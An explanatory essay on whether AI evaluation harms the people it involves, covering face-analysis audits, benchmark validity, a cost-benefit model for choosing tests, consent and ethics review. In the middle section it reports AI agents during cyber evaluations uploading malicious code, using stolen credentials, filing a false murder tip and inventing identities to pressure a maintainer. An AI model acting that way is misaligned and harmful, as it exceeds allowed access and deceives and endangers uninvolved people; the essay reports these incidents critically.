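# Fairness critiques of AI evaluation, and whether evaluation can harm the people it assesses

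## What AI evaluation involves and which people it affects

AI evaluation means comparing what an AI system does with what it should do. Developers evaluate systems before and after release, buyers use the results to choose between products, and regulators increasingly ask for them. Every evaluation also involves people who supply the photographs or texts used as test material, judge the outputs, or receive a score or decision from the system under test. Fairness critiques hold that testing can treat these people unfairly by exposing, mislabelling, stigmatising or excluding them. In *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024) observe that work on AI ethics has concentrated on the finished product and has often overlooked harm that happens earlier, including harm from the tests.

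### The main kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed dataset and a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Each item pairs an input with the answer that counts as correct, the "ground truth". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems on which a language model earns credit when its answer exactly matches the stored one. Benchmarks now matter outside research too, since the European Union's AI Act gives them a part in judging the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*).

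A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems, by benchmark score or by votes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a running comparison of commercial programs that guess a person's age from a photograph. Which program leads depends on the photographs. The August 2025 edition of *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on police mugshots of people aged 18 to 24, the newer of two Innovatrics programs was wrong by an average of 1.9 years, against 2.4 for a program from Cognitec. On visa photographs, the Cognitec program was more accurate, with an average error of 2.6 years against 3.0. The ranking also changes with the demographic group and with the age threshold a customer cares about, according to *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* (Singal, 2026).

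A fairness audit checks whether products treat groups of people unequally. The auditor may be the product's maker, a hired firm or an outsider. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) audited face-analysis products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. It found that Clarifai's product correctly identified the gender of lighter-skinned men 19.1 percentage points more often than that of darker-skinned women.

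In red-teaming, testers look for a system's faults by trying to make it misbehave. A red-teamer might spend a day prompting a chatbot to produce abuse, then read and label the output.

A live trial tests a system on people going about their ordinary lives. For one week in January 2012, Facebook randomly varied the ranking of the news feed for more than 600,000 users who did not know they were in an experiment.

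### One test, from photographs to a published score

Suppose a company sells age-checking software to online wine shops. A customer looks into a phone camera and the software estimates their age. Anyone it estimates to be under 25 has to show identification. An outside laboratory wants to know how well the software works, and whether it works equally well for everyone.

The laboratory first needs photographs of faces, and the people in them are its data subjects. They may have agreed to this or know nothing about it. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, a Sony AI face and body dataset with 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The subjects consented, were paid, and can withdraw their data at any time and keep the money. Collection cost about $10.75 per image, plus fixed costs of around $450,000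 for legal work, quality checks and a data platform. NIST instead ran its age test on around eleven million existing photographs from visa files, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. Hanaoka and colleagues acknowledge permission from the agencies that held the pictures.

Next, the laboratory brings in raters, also called annotators, to label the photographs. A date of birth may be on file, but skin tone usually is not. Raji and colleagues took ethnicity labels from celebrity fan websites and checked skin type by eye. Xiang and colleagues asked the subjects for their pronouns and ancestry, and paid annotators for tasks such as tracing the outline of a face. Someone who guesses a stranger's race or gender from a picture can guess wrong, and the wrong label then becomes the test's ground truth.

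Evaluation also involves red-teamers, who might hold a parent's photograph up to the camera or draw on a moustache. Gupta and colleagues report that testers in comparable research have worn special glasses to defeat face recognition, and that critics have complained that the resulting papers showed the testers' faces unblurred.

Then the laboratory runs the software and works out a score. The usual one is the mean absolute error: take the gap in years between each estimate and the true age, ignore whether it is too high or too low, and average over everyone. For *n* people with gaps *e*₁ to *e*ₙ,

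MAE = (|*e*₁| + |*e*₂| + … + |*e*ₙ|) / *n*.

Suppose the software estimates the ages of three 17-year-olds as 18, 19 and 26. Its errors are 1, 2 and 9 years, so its mean absolute error is 4. A rival product that estimates all three at 22 has a larger mean absolute error, 5, but it would stop all three teenagers at the 25 threshold, while the first product would allow one of them to buy wine. NIST therefore also reports a false positive rate, the share of under-age people whom a program places above the threshold. In May 2026 a program from the company Dermalog had the lowest such rate for the 25-year threshold, 0.017, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

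Finally, the laboratory publishes its results, overall and by group. The table might list women and men, several regions of birth and six skin types. Most people in those groups were not involved in the test, but anyone who reads the table learns something about how the product handles faces like theirs.

The wine shop's customers are the scored persons, people about whom the system gives a score or a decision with some consequence. A test on stored photographs doesn't involve them, and the software assesses them only after the shop has read the results and bought it. In a live trial they are involved from the start, so a 30-year-old whom the software takes for 22 has to show a passport while the laboratory collects its data.

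"The people being assessed" can mean any of these groups, and much confusion comes from treating them as one. A data subject may lose control of a photograph, a harm that better pay for raters would not address. A red-teamer may be distressed by a day of abusive text. A scored person may be refused a sale or, in more serious cases, a job, and a group may acquire a reputation from a table of error rates. One person can also belong to several of these groups, as when someone whose visa photograph is in the test set is later scored when trying to buy wine.

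### Two kinds of harm

Allocative harm is the loss of a resource or opportunity, such as a job, a loan or medical treatment. Raji and colleagues mention transgender Uber drivers who could not start work because a face-analysis check had locked them out of their accounts.

Representational harm is harm to a group's standing. According to Rauh, Mellor and colleagues in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, it occurs when someone is shown in a negative, stereotypical or unfair way because of their identity, and it can affect people who never read the text. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) distinguish three forms in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. Stereotyping treats a group's members as sharing a trait, sometimes a flattering one, that distinguishes them from everyone else and supposedly marks who really belongs. Demeaning lowers a group by setting it apart,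 for example by calling its members deviant. Erasure denies differences that matter to people, as in the claim that bisexuality is not real. Xiang and colleagues found stereotyping and demeaning when they tested BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images. When asked neutrally what a person's occupation was, it sometimes replied "drug dealer" or "prostitute", and these answers varied with ancestry and pronouns.

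Corvi and colleagues define the harm as reinforcing a social hierarchy, and they say it begins as soon as a system produces the output, whether or not anyone's beliefs change. That seems too strong for at least some test outputs. A demeaning sentence that one red-teamer reads and deletes probably has little effect on the standing of the group it demeans, though it may affect the red-teamer.

Researchers do not find allocative and representational harm equally easy to measure. Rauh and colleagues mapped existing benchmarks for harmful language and found none that directly measured who ends up without a resource or opportunity. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a survey of AI ethics measures (not the similarly titled paper by Bean and colleagues), links 198 measures to allocative harm and only 104 to representational harm. These findings are compatible because a measure can indicate a risk of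 harm without recording whether the harm occurred. For example, unequal error rates in a hiring tool suggest that some applicants may lose out, but researchers can compute those rates without tracking what happens to the applicants.

Tests can also cause the representational harm they are meant to detect. Raji and colleagues sorted the celebrities in their dataset into male and female because commercial products use those categories, and they concede that this excludes people who do not present as a stereotypical man or woman.

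### From an idea to a number

A disaggregated result is a test result reported separately for each group. In the *Saving Face* audit, Microsoft's product got people's ages right, within an eight-year margin, in 74 per cent of cases. Disaggregation showed that the rate was 29 percentage points higher for lighter-skinned women than for darker-skinned women, a gap that is not visible in the overall figure. The method is limited in practice because each further division leaves fewer people per group. Splitting FHIBE by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone together produces 1,234 groups, and the median group has nine images.

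Measuring an abstract idea requires operationalisation, which means choosing something measurable to stand for it. GSM8K, for example, measures multi-step mathematical reasoning by the share of exactly matching answers. A fairness evaluation might use the gap between two groups' error rates, which is one of several possible formulas. Corvi and colleagues argue for separating disputes about what counts as demeaning from disputes about whether a given test detects it, since people can agree on the first and still disagree on the second.

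Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. BBQ, a test of social bias, shows how construct validity can fail. In one item, the model reads roughly that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be reproducing a stereotype, or it may just be bad at working out what follows from a short passage.

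Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether accuracy on BBQ measures bias or reasoning ability. If it measured bias, its ranking of the models should resemble the rankings from other bias benchmarks. The average correlation was stronger with the rankings from reasoning benchmarks, by 0.15 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias figure that companies publish with a new model. A developer could therefore raise it by improving the model's reasoning, and announce progress on bias even though no group would notice a difference.

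The finding is limited because the comparison left out BBQ's separate bias score, and because bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another anyway. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because bias is several different things. Still, the problem is not unique to BBQ. Only just over half of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any evidence of validity, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls many benchmarks largely useless for this reason.

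### The critique and the standing reply

In its simplest form, the critique is that audits "may harm the very populations these measures are meant to protect", as Raji and colleagues write. Their own dataset is an example. Black celebrities were scarce in the collection they drew on, so equal representation required using a larger share of the available pictures of them. They estimate that a picture of a Black person was twice as likely to end up in the test as a picture of a White person, so any loss of privacy from being included was more likely to affect Black celebrities.

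The usual reply is that without tests, unfair systems go unnoticed and hurt more people. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) says that deciding not to evaluate something also has ethical consequences. Xiang and colleagues, for example, list the options for a developer who wants to check an image model for bias but has no responsibly sourced pictures, and the last one is to do nothing.

Some evidence supports the reply. Earlier audits had publicly criticised Microsoft and Amazon over gender classification, and both companies then released new versions. By the time of *Saving Face*, their largest gaps between groups on that task were 0.25 and 0.5 percentage points, while Clarifai, which had not been publicly audited, had a gap of 19.1 points. The timing is consistent with the audits having caused the improvement, but three companies are too few to prove it. More recent results from NIST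 are mixed. Biometric Update reported in May 2026 that group disparities were shrinking among the newest age-estimation programs. However, Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that disparities have persisted in software that checks whether two photographs show the same person, even as the leading programs changed.

Both claims can be true. Gupta and colleagues treat choosing a test as weighing what evaluators learn from it against the harm and expense it causes, which leaves open whether they could have learned as much from a less harmful test. Raji and colleagues clearly accept both claims, since they set out the critique and publish their audit in the same paper.

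## When an evaluation counts as harming someone

People who say that an evaluation harmed someone may mean that the system being tested did damage, that the testing itself did, or that the evaluators wronged someone without causing measurable damage. These complaints call for different remedies, so it helps to separate them before asking how much harm a test may do.

### Harm from the system, harm from the test, and wrongs without harm

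Gupta and colleagues cite an analysis of 130 medical AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved. It found no assessment at more than one site for 93 of them, including 54 high-risk devices. A patient at a different kind of hospital may then get a wrong reading because nobody checked the device on people like her. In that case the device harms her, and the test's only failing is that it was too narrow to catch the fault, so the remedy is more testing.

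In other cases, the victim would not have been harmed without the test. Companies check whether AI models could help hackers by setting "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told its models in some of these exercises that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built the exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how one model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one belonging to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. More testing of this kind would cause more such harm,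 so the remedy is to make the tests safer.

People can have a complaint about a test even if it did them no identifiable damage. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The submission went to the spam records and never reached an officer, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases of this type as having "minimal real-world impact", which seems right if impact means damage. The police still objected that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". A false tip about a killing arguably wrongs those families even if a filter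 catches it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious case the same month. It ran a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to press a human maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) nevertheless counts nine runs of its Mythos 5 model that "impacted real people and organizations". Both statements can be true, because someone who receives lies and malicious files from a stranger's experiment has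 reason to object even if she deletes them.

When an evaluation causes no measured harm, that can also be luck. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The maintainer's complaint is like that of a pedestrian who reasonably resents a driver for running a red light, even though the car missed them.

### Compared with what?

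A test harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. "Otherwise" might mean no test, a different test, or release without testing, and whether the test counts as harmful often depends on which is meant.

In the earlier example, the age-checking software takes a 30-year-old for 22 during a live trial, and she can't buy wine because she doesn't have her passport with her. If the shop would otherwise have sold her the wine without checking her age, the trial harmed her. If the shop would otherwise have installed the same software untested, she still couldn't have bought the wine, and the trial may spare later customers the same problem. If the laboratory could have learned as much from stored photographs, the trial harmed her unnecessarily.

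It would help to state claims of harm the way researchers state experimental results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which concerns trials of how AI affects people, asks that every claim name the population, the change in outcome, the period and the alternative for comparison. To meet that standard, "The trial harmed customers" could become "Compared with checking stored photographs, the trial prevented 30 adult customers from making a purchase over one week," which also shows what the laboratory should have done instead.

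The standard defence of testing is that untested systems hurt more people. This compares testing a system with releasing it untested, which is fair when the release would have gone ahead anyway and the evaluator had no say in it. An outside body such as AISI can often make this argument. A company that both tests and releases a product has a weaker case, because it could also decline to release. It can't excuse the harm its test does by pointing to something worse it would otherwise have chosen to do.

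Even an outside evaluator should be judged against other tests it could have run. AISI left the internet open to measure what the models were capable of and to let agents download tools. But AISI also says that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It could therefore have run a more restricted version of the exercise, perhaps with some loss of realism, and the comparison with that version counts against AISI.

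Baselines matter much less in deciding whether someone was wronged than in deciding whether they were harmed. Two of the organisations whose systems Claude entered had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Even if one of them had ended up better off, because it learned about its weak passwords before a criminal did, it could still complain that nobody had asked its permission.

### Weighing information against harm

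Gupta and colleagues offer a formal model of how a team might choose between tests. It gives each possible evaluation *a* a score, its utility:

*U*(*a*) = E[IG(*a*)] − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ E[EHⱼ(*a*)] − E[cost(*a*)]

The team then picks the evaluation with the highest score from *A*, the set of options it is considering. The terms mean the following:

- IG(*a*) is the information gain, meaning the value of what the team learns about the gap between what the system does and what it should do.
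- EHⱼ(*a*) is the ethical harm that the evaluation does to one particular value, numbered *j*. Privacy might be value 1 and fairness value 2.
- *w*ⱼ is the weight on that value, which may reflect the team's priorities or a regulator's demands. The symbol Σⱼ means "add up over all the values".
- cost(*a*) covers money, labour and time.
- E[ ] means the expected value, an average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It is there because the team has to choose before it knows what will happen. A 1 per cent chance of 100 units of harm counts as 1 unit.

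The model puts knowledge, injury and money on a single scale, and there is no agreed way to do that. Gupta and colleagues accept this. They intend the formula to prompt reflection and do not suggest that a good design is easy to identify.

They also refine the information term in a way that does a lot of work. What a team learns has value mainly through what it does next, so they propose replacing the information gain with the evaluation gain,

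EG(*a*) = E[*U*(best action after the test) − *U*(no action)].

Their example is software that predicts which students will drop out. Critics complain that developers test the accuracy of the predictions but neglect whether they help anyone intervene. If a school cannot help the students it identifies, the evaluation gain is zero, however accurate the software. Even a small harm to students then gives the evaluation a negative score. Critics of an evaluation can therefore usefully ask what the evaluators would have done differently if the result had come out the other way.

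This example compares two tests that yield the same information at the same cost. For simplicity, it uses only one ethical value, with a weight of 1.

| | Spread-out test | Concentrated test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People harmed | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harm to each | 1 | 100 |
| Total harm | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Information gain | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost | 500 | 500 |
| Score | 3,500 | 3,500 |

The model ranks the two tests equally, but most people would not if 1 unit is a minute's delay at a checkout and 100 units is a lost job. If the concentrated test yielded slightly more information, 5,001 units, the model would rank it higher. The sum also doesn't show who the ten people are. They could all come from one small minority, perhaps because the team wanted more data on it.

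Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that two protocols with equal expected harm can distribute it very differently. The weights as they stand don't solve this problem, since they attach to kinds of harm and not to people. A team could count unequal burdens as a further harm, under the heading of fairness. With a penalty of 500, for example, the concentrated test would drop to 3,000. But the formula doesn't determine whether the penalty should be 500 or 50, so the team has to settle the moral question before it can set the number.

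### Caps and consent

Gupta and colleagues mention, as an alternative, ruling out any evaluation whose expected harm exceeds a threshold. They apply the threshold to total harm, so it doesn't distinguish between the two tests above, which both total 1,000. A cap on the harm to each person would distinguish between them. With a cap of 10 units, the spread-out test passes and the concentrated one fails.

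The cap has to specify whether it limits risks or outcomes. Suppose each of 1,000 people faces a 1 per cent chance of 100 units of harm. Each person's expected harm is 1 unit, as in the spread-out test, but afterwards about ten people have suffered 100 units each, as in the concentrated one. Many live tests of dangerous machinery have this structure. A cap on expected harm would allow them, while a cap on the worst outcome would forbid them and almost everything else, since nearly any activity could conceivably kill someone. A workable rule probably has to limit both the size of a possible injury and its probability.

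A defender of the sum can object that a cap may allow more harm than it prevents. Suppose the concentrated test would reveal a fault that will otherwise harm 10,000 people by 100 units each. Refusing to harm ten people then means allowing the same harm to 10,000. The objection is serious if the forecast is reliable, but often it isn't, and the people making it tend to want the test to go ahead. Gupta and colleagues warn that developers can easily engage in wishful thinking, playing down immediate harm in favour of "more abstract expected long-term benefits". A cap has the advantage that nobody can get round it with an optimistic estimate of the benefits.

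Consent also matters. If the ten people are well-paid volunteers who understand the risk and could comfortably refuse, concentrating the harm on them is much easier to defend than imposing a small harm on a thousand people who know nothing about it. But evaluators can only get consent from people they can identify and ask, and the Philadelphia families and the open-source maintainer were not participants. A reasonable approach is to first discard any test that breaches the cap for someone who hasn't agreed to more, then use the sum to choose among the rest.

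### Facebook, Tay and Tesla

Three cases that Gupta and colleagues discuss put pressure on different terms in the formula.

In 2012, Facebook ran a news-feed experiment on over 600,000 users without their knowledge to test whether the moods of friends' posts affect people's own moods. Critics said it was wrong to give some users a feed that the company expected to make them feel worse, and some called for a federal investigation. But it was not obvious beforehand which feed that would be, because some earlier research had found that people react badly to other people's cheerful posts, out of envy. People could therefore disagree about which feed should be expected to do harm, and a formula can't settle that disagreement.

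The model also handles the missing consent awkwardly. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the backlash can be treated as a loss of utility. By that measure, Facebook would have done better to keep the experiment secret and so avoid the backlash. But the users were complaining that Facebook had not told them, so a version of the model that favours secrecy omits part of what was wrong. A team could add a term for using people without permission, but it would have to recognise this as a wrong before assigning it a value.

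Facebook could have asked users to opt in. Gupta and colleagues point out that the results would then have been less informative, since people who volunteer for an experiment may differ from those who don't. Another option is debriefing, or telling participants afterwards what the researchers did. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends it for online experiments that advance disclosure would spoil. Debriefing isn't consent, but it takes little effort, preserves the comparison, and gives people a chance to complain.

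Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows how a forecast of harm can be wrong. Microsoft ran user studies and stress tests before it put Tay on Twitter in 2016, hoping to learn from a larger group of users. The offline tests had suggested little danger, so the expected harm presumably looked small. But people exploited a vulnerability, Tay produced offensive words and images, and Microsoft had to withdraw it within 24 hours. Gupta and colleagues contrast this with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which studies the whole range of possible accidents and requires extra safety margins where the estimates are uncertain. For a chatbot, a margin might have meant inviting only a few hundred users and having a person watch the output.

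Tay also shows that comparing a test with a release can be meaningless when they are the same event. Microsoft's live test was the release, so the company could not say that the test had protected the public from an untested bot. It is more useful to compare the live test with the smaller trial.

The difficulty with Tesla's road testing is the harm it can cause. California lets companies evaluate self-driving systems on public roads, and Gupta and colleagues report that Tesla's Autopilot was involved in several fatal crashes during such training and testing. Road tests provide information that is hard to get elsewhere, since simulators are poor at reproducing bad weather, erratic drivers and objects in the road. Critics mostly accept this, but they object that companies can start road tests before they have done enough safer testing. One proposal is to require cars to pass a vision test first,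 similar to the one for human drivers.

The formula can favour the company at the expense of other road users. Suppose a road test has the figures used above: 5,000 units of information, 1,000 of harm and 500 of cost. A programme that starts on a closed track yields the same information, reduces the harm to 700 and raises the cost to 900. It scores 3,400, less than the road test's 3,500, because the road test saves the company 400 units and adds only 300 units of harm, but other road users bear that harm. If the company also underestimates the harm to strangers, the formula favours the road test even more.

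Law can change that calculation. In the late 1960s American courts began to hold car makers liable when a vehicle's design made injuries in a crash worse. Harm to other people could then cost a manufacturer money, so a company concerned only with its own budget had a reason to choose the safer test and pay for crashes with dummies. These tests now cost between about $100,000 and $1 million each.

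A crash during a road test leaves its victims worse off than if the car had stayed in the garage. Whether the test did harm on balance to road users as a group also depends on how many crashes human drivers would have caused over the same miles.

### The A/B illusion

Defenders of the Facebook experiment have a reply that would apply to many live tests. Technology companies constantly run A/B tests, in which they give some users version A of a product and others version B, then compare the results. Facebook could have given either version of the feed to everybody without asking, and few people would have called that unethical experimentation. Yet people were outraged when it gave each version to some users and measured the difference. The research ethicist Michelle Meyer calls this inconsistency the "A/B illusion".

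Experiments provide evidence that people do reason this way. In one scenario, described in Nautilus' *Our aversion to A/B testing on humans is dangerous*, a hospital director wants to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety procedures. The director can print the procedures on doctors' badges, print them on posters, or randomly assign patients to a doctor with a badge or a room with a poster and compare infection rates. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, found that people generally rated the comparison as the least appropriate option. Doctors answered similarly. One reason, according to Geisinger's *New research shows disapproval of randomized controlled trials* (2019), is that people often assume experts already know what works. In a slide presentation on the research, Meyer (2019) argues that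 health systems, businesses, schools and governments often have an ethical obligation to experiment to find out what their policies do.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) dispute the finding in *Experimentation Aversion*, arguing that the statistical analysis was faulty and that correcting it removes the effect in all seven scenarios they tested, of the nine in the original paper. In six studies of their own, published as *Critical Condition*, people disliked an experiment no more than they disliked the worst policy in it. People found an experiment acceptable if they found every policy in it acceptable, even when it involved deception and was run without consent.

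Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) responded in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* by having the same people rate both policies and the test, and still found the effect. Later, a group led by Mazar reported that the aversion was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that Mazar's group reproduced the original result when it repeated the original study, and that the failures came from versions with altered scenarios. The effect seems real in some settings, but how far it extends is unclear.

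Even if the illusion is common, it would explain why people object to harmless experiments without showing that a given experiment is harmless. The reply needs both versions to be acceptable for everyone, and it is strongest when nobody knows which is better. Badges and posters meet those conditions. The news feed is less clear, because it is doubtful that users would have accepted a gloomier feed for everybody so that Facebook could study its effect on their mood. If they wouldn't have, they were objecting to one of the versions and there was no illusion. AISI's exercise doesn't meet the conditions at all, because no one proposes to give the whole public unfiltered hacking agents with an open internet connection.

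### Ethics boards and what they miss

Medical researchers face the same tradeoff between knowledge and harm. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must review and approve a proposed study before it starts, so the team that wants the knowledge doesn't make the decision alone.

The rules on placebos show how such a board can reason. Giving some patients a dummy pill can provide a rigorous test of a drug, but those patients go without treatment. According to Gupta and colleagues, guidelines permit this when no proven treatment exists for the disorder, and also when patients risk at most "temporary discomfort or delay in relief of symptoms". The first condition ensures that patients don't miss out on something already known to work, and the second limits what any one patient may suffer. Neither depends on how much the researchers hope to learn. The board would probably approve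 the age-checking trial, since an adult customer risks a short delay or a missed bottle of wine. It would probably reject a trial that randomly switched off a proven safety filter for some users of a mental-health chatbot.

Existing review boards leave large gaps in the oversight of AI tests because their rules depend on what counts as research with human subjects. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* reports an experiment that showed different vaccination adverts to Meta's users in six countries. The researchers didn't ask for consent, and a university board approved this because the researchers saw only aggregate figures. That reasoning protects privacy but has little bearing on what the adverts might do to the people who see them. Checking the test scenarios for *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) needed no board review because it did not count as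 human-subjects research. The paper warns that someone might use the benchmark to judge human rights workers, and strongly objects to that use. A review limited to the annotators would not have considered that risk.

Conference rules have a similar gap. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires a checklist, which *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) reproduces with its answers. In one question, researchers must say whether their paper describes the risks to "study participants", whether they disclosed those risks, and whether a board approved the work. The maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive was not a study participant, so an evaluator could answer every part of the question truthfully without mentioning him.

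Recent proposals are mostly for evaluators to report more. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that each evaluation report state its human-subjects ethics, oversight and safeguards "where relevant". The guidelines for randomised trials contain 33 recommendations that funders, journals and internal governance bodies could use to review a study. American environmental law is a precedent for this kind of documentation. Since 1970 it has required federal agencies to study and record the environmental effects of their plans before deciding, but not to choose the least damaging plan. Gupta and colleagues list complaints that the forecasts are often inaccurate, that nobody follows up, that agencies use exemptions as loopholes, and that reviews delay clean-energy projects. An ethics section in an evaluation report could have similar problems, particularly if the evaluator decides where it is relevant.

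Gupta and colleagues would go further and have third-party boards review evaluations in advance, above all those that affect people outside the laboratory who haven't consented. They say evaluators now usually record such concerns internally, or an outsider audits them afterwards. In 2026, for example, AISI and Anthropic each asked METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for an outside review after the incidents had happened.

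It is hard to know whether a board would have prevented them. Anthropic believed its exercises were sealed off, and a board reading the same plans might have believed it too. A board would have had a better chance in AISI's case, because the open connection was in the plan. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. A board that asked AISI to justify the risk again for each new generation of models would at least have raised the question. AISI now requires a justification whenever a test will have internet access.

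## People as test material: consent, exposure and group labels

Testing face-analysis software for bias requires photographs of many people, sorted into groups. Evaluators have rarely asked those people for consent, and some of those photographed would dispute their assigned group. The harm to any one person is usually small and hard to trace. The stronger complaints are that evaluators use people without permission, and that the risk falls most heavily on the groups the tests are supposed to help.

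### The *Saving Face* audit

Raji and colleagues examined both complaints using their own audit as an example. They ran it in October 2019, so its scores don't show how today's products perform. They built their test set, CelebSET, from IMDB-WIKI, a public collection of celebrity photographs. They chose 20 of the most photographed people in each of four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. For each person they picked ten smiling pictures and ten unsmiling ones, 1,600 in all.

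They then tested each company's product on five tasks: guessing the person's gender, guessing their age, naming them, detecting a smile, and finding the face in the picture. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the groups on which each product did best and worst.

| | Gender | Age | Name | Smile | Finding the face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 | 3.90 | 8.02 | 4.25 |
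| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 | 6.71 | 9.75 | 0.75 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 | 10.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |

Darker-skinned women most often had the worst results and lighter-skinned men the best, although all three products were worst at detecting the smiles of lighter-skinned men. Microsoft and Amazon had tiny gaps on gender, the task that earlier audits (*Gender Shades* and its follow-up) had covered, but gaps of about 29 points on age. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the tasks on which auditors embarrass them. Clarifai had a smaller age gap, but its product was inaccurate overall, getting only 55 per cent of ages right even with an eight-year margin.

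The audit also raised a doubt about the gender task itself. A program that sorts faces into male and female can harm transgender and non-binary people even when its makers have closed every gap between the groups. Auditors who help companies improve such a program may also make it respectable.

Publishing the audit also created what Raji and colleagues call a tension between transparency and overexposure. If auditors explain exactly how they built a test, others can check it and see its limits, but companies can also train their products on the test pictures. Naming the companies puts pressure on them, and some respond by making their products harder to test. IBM removed face recognition from its public service in September 2019, and Kairos, another audited company, put its services behind an expensive paywall. Outsiders could no longer easily test products that business customers might still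 be using. Openness also exposes the people in the photographs, because Raji and colleagues released the full set of pictures with the labels attached.

### Equal numbers, unequal exposure

A short calculation shows how much more a balanced test exposes the group with fewer pictures in the source collection. Suppose the collection holds *N*_B pictures of Black people and *N*_W of White people, and the evaluators take *k* of each. The chance that they use a given picture is *k*/*N*_B in the first group and *k*/*N*_W in the second. Dividing one by the other gives

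relative exposure = (*k*/*N*_B) / (*k*/*N*_W) = *N*_W/*N*_B.

The *k* cancels out, so a smaller test exposes fewer people but doesn't make the exposure any more equal.

Raji and colleagues' counts imply that pictures of Black celebrities were about 11.4 times as likely to be used in CelebSET as pictures of White celebrities. They list 29,613 pictures of Black people in the source and 338,896 of White people. CelebSET has 800 of each, or 2.7 per cent of the Black group and 0.24 per cent of the White group. Raji and colleagues estimate that pictures of Black celebrities were only twice as likely to be used, and do not show how they calculated this.

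Perhaps they were thinking of people rather than pictures. Black celebrities had fewer pictures each, so the ratio for people would be lower than 11.4. But it would fall to two only if White celebrities had nearly six times as many pictures each as Black celebrities, and the paper doesn't report how many people there were. Their estimate is about pictures, and for pictures eleven seems right. That figure is an average, since the auditors picked heavily photographed stars and a little-known actor of either race was at almost no risk.

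If the auditors had drawn the 1,600 pictures in proportion to the source, only about 129 would have shown Black people, and the margin of error on the results for Black faces would have been about two and a half times as wide. When a source is skewed, privacy is in tension with representation, because evaluators can measure a minority precisely only by using more of its members' pictures.

The extra exposure probably does little damage to film stars, because their pictures were already public. Raji and colleagues concede that the celebrities never agreed to this use and that the auditors had no practical way to reach them. Letting people opt out wouldn't have helped much, since few would ever learn they were in the dataset. Each removal would also change the test, so later scores would no longer be comparable with earlier ones.

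The same pressure to find more minority faces has led to worse treatment of people who are not famous. Raji and colleagues mention a startup that made a deal with Zimbabwe's government for the faces of millions of citizens, taken from street cameras, transport security and a national database. In 2019, contractors working on a Google project to improve recognition of darker skin described being told to approach homeless people, offer them $5 gift cards and mislead them about the face scans. "They're the least likely to say anything to the media," one former contractor said, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (2019). If the account is accurate, the people scanned agreed to take part without knowing what was actually happening.

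### Flickr users, visa applicants and the dead

IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset, also from 2019, was meant to give researchers a more varied collection of faces. IBM took pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr that had Creative Commons licences, which allow anyone to reuse a picture. Neither the people who uploaded the photographs nor the people in them had agreed to their use in a face-recognition dataset. Xiang and colleagues call it a common mistake to think that such a licence resolves privacy concerns. The photographer can grant it without asking the people in the picture, such as guests at a wedding.

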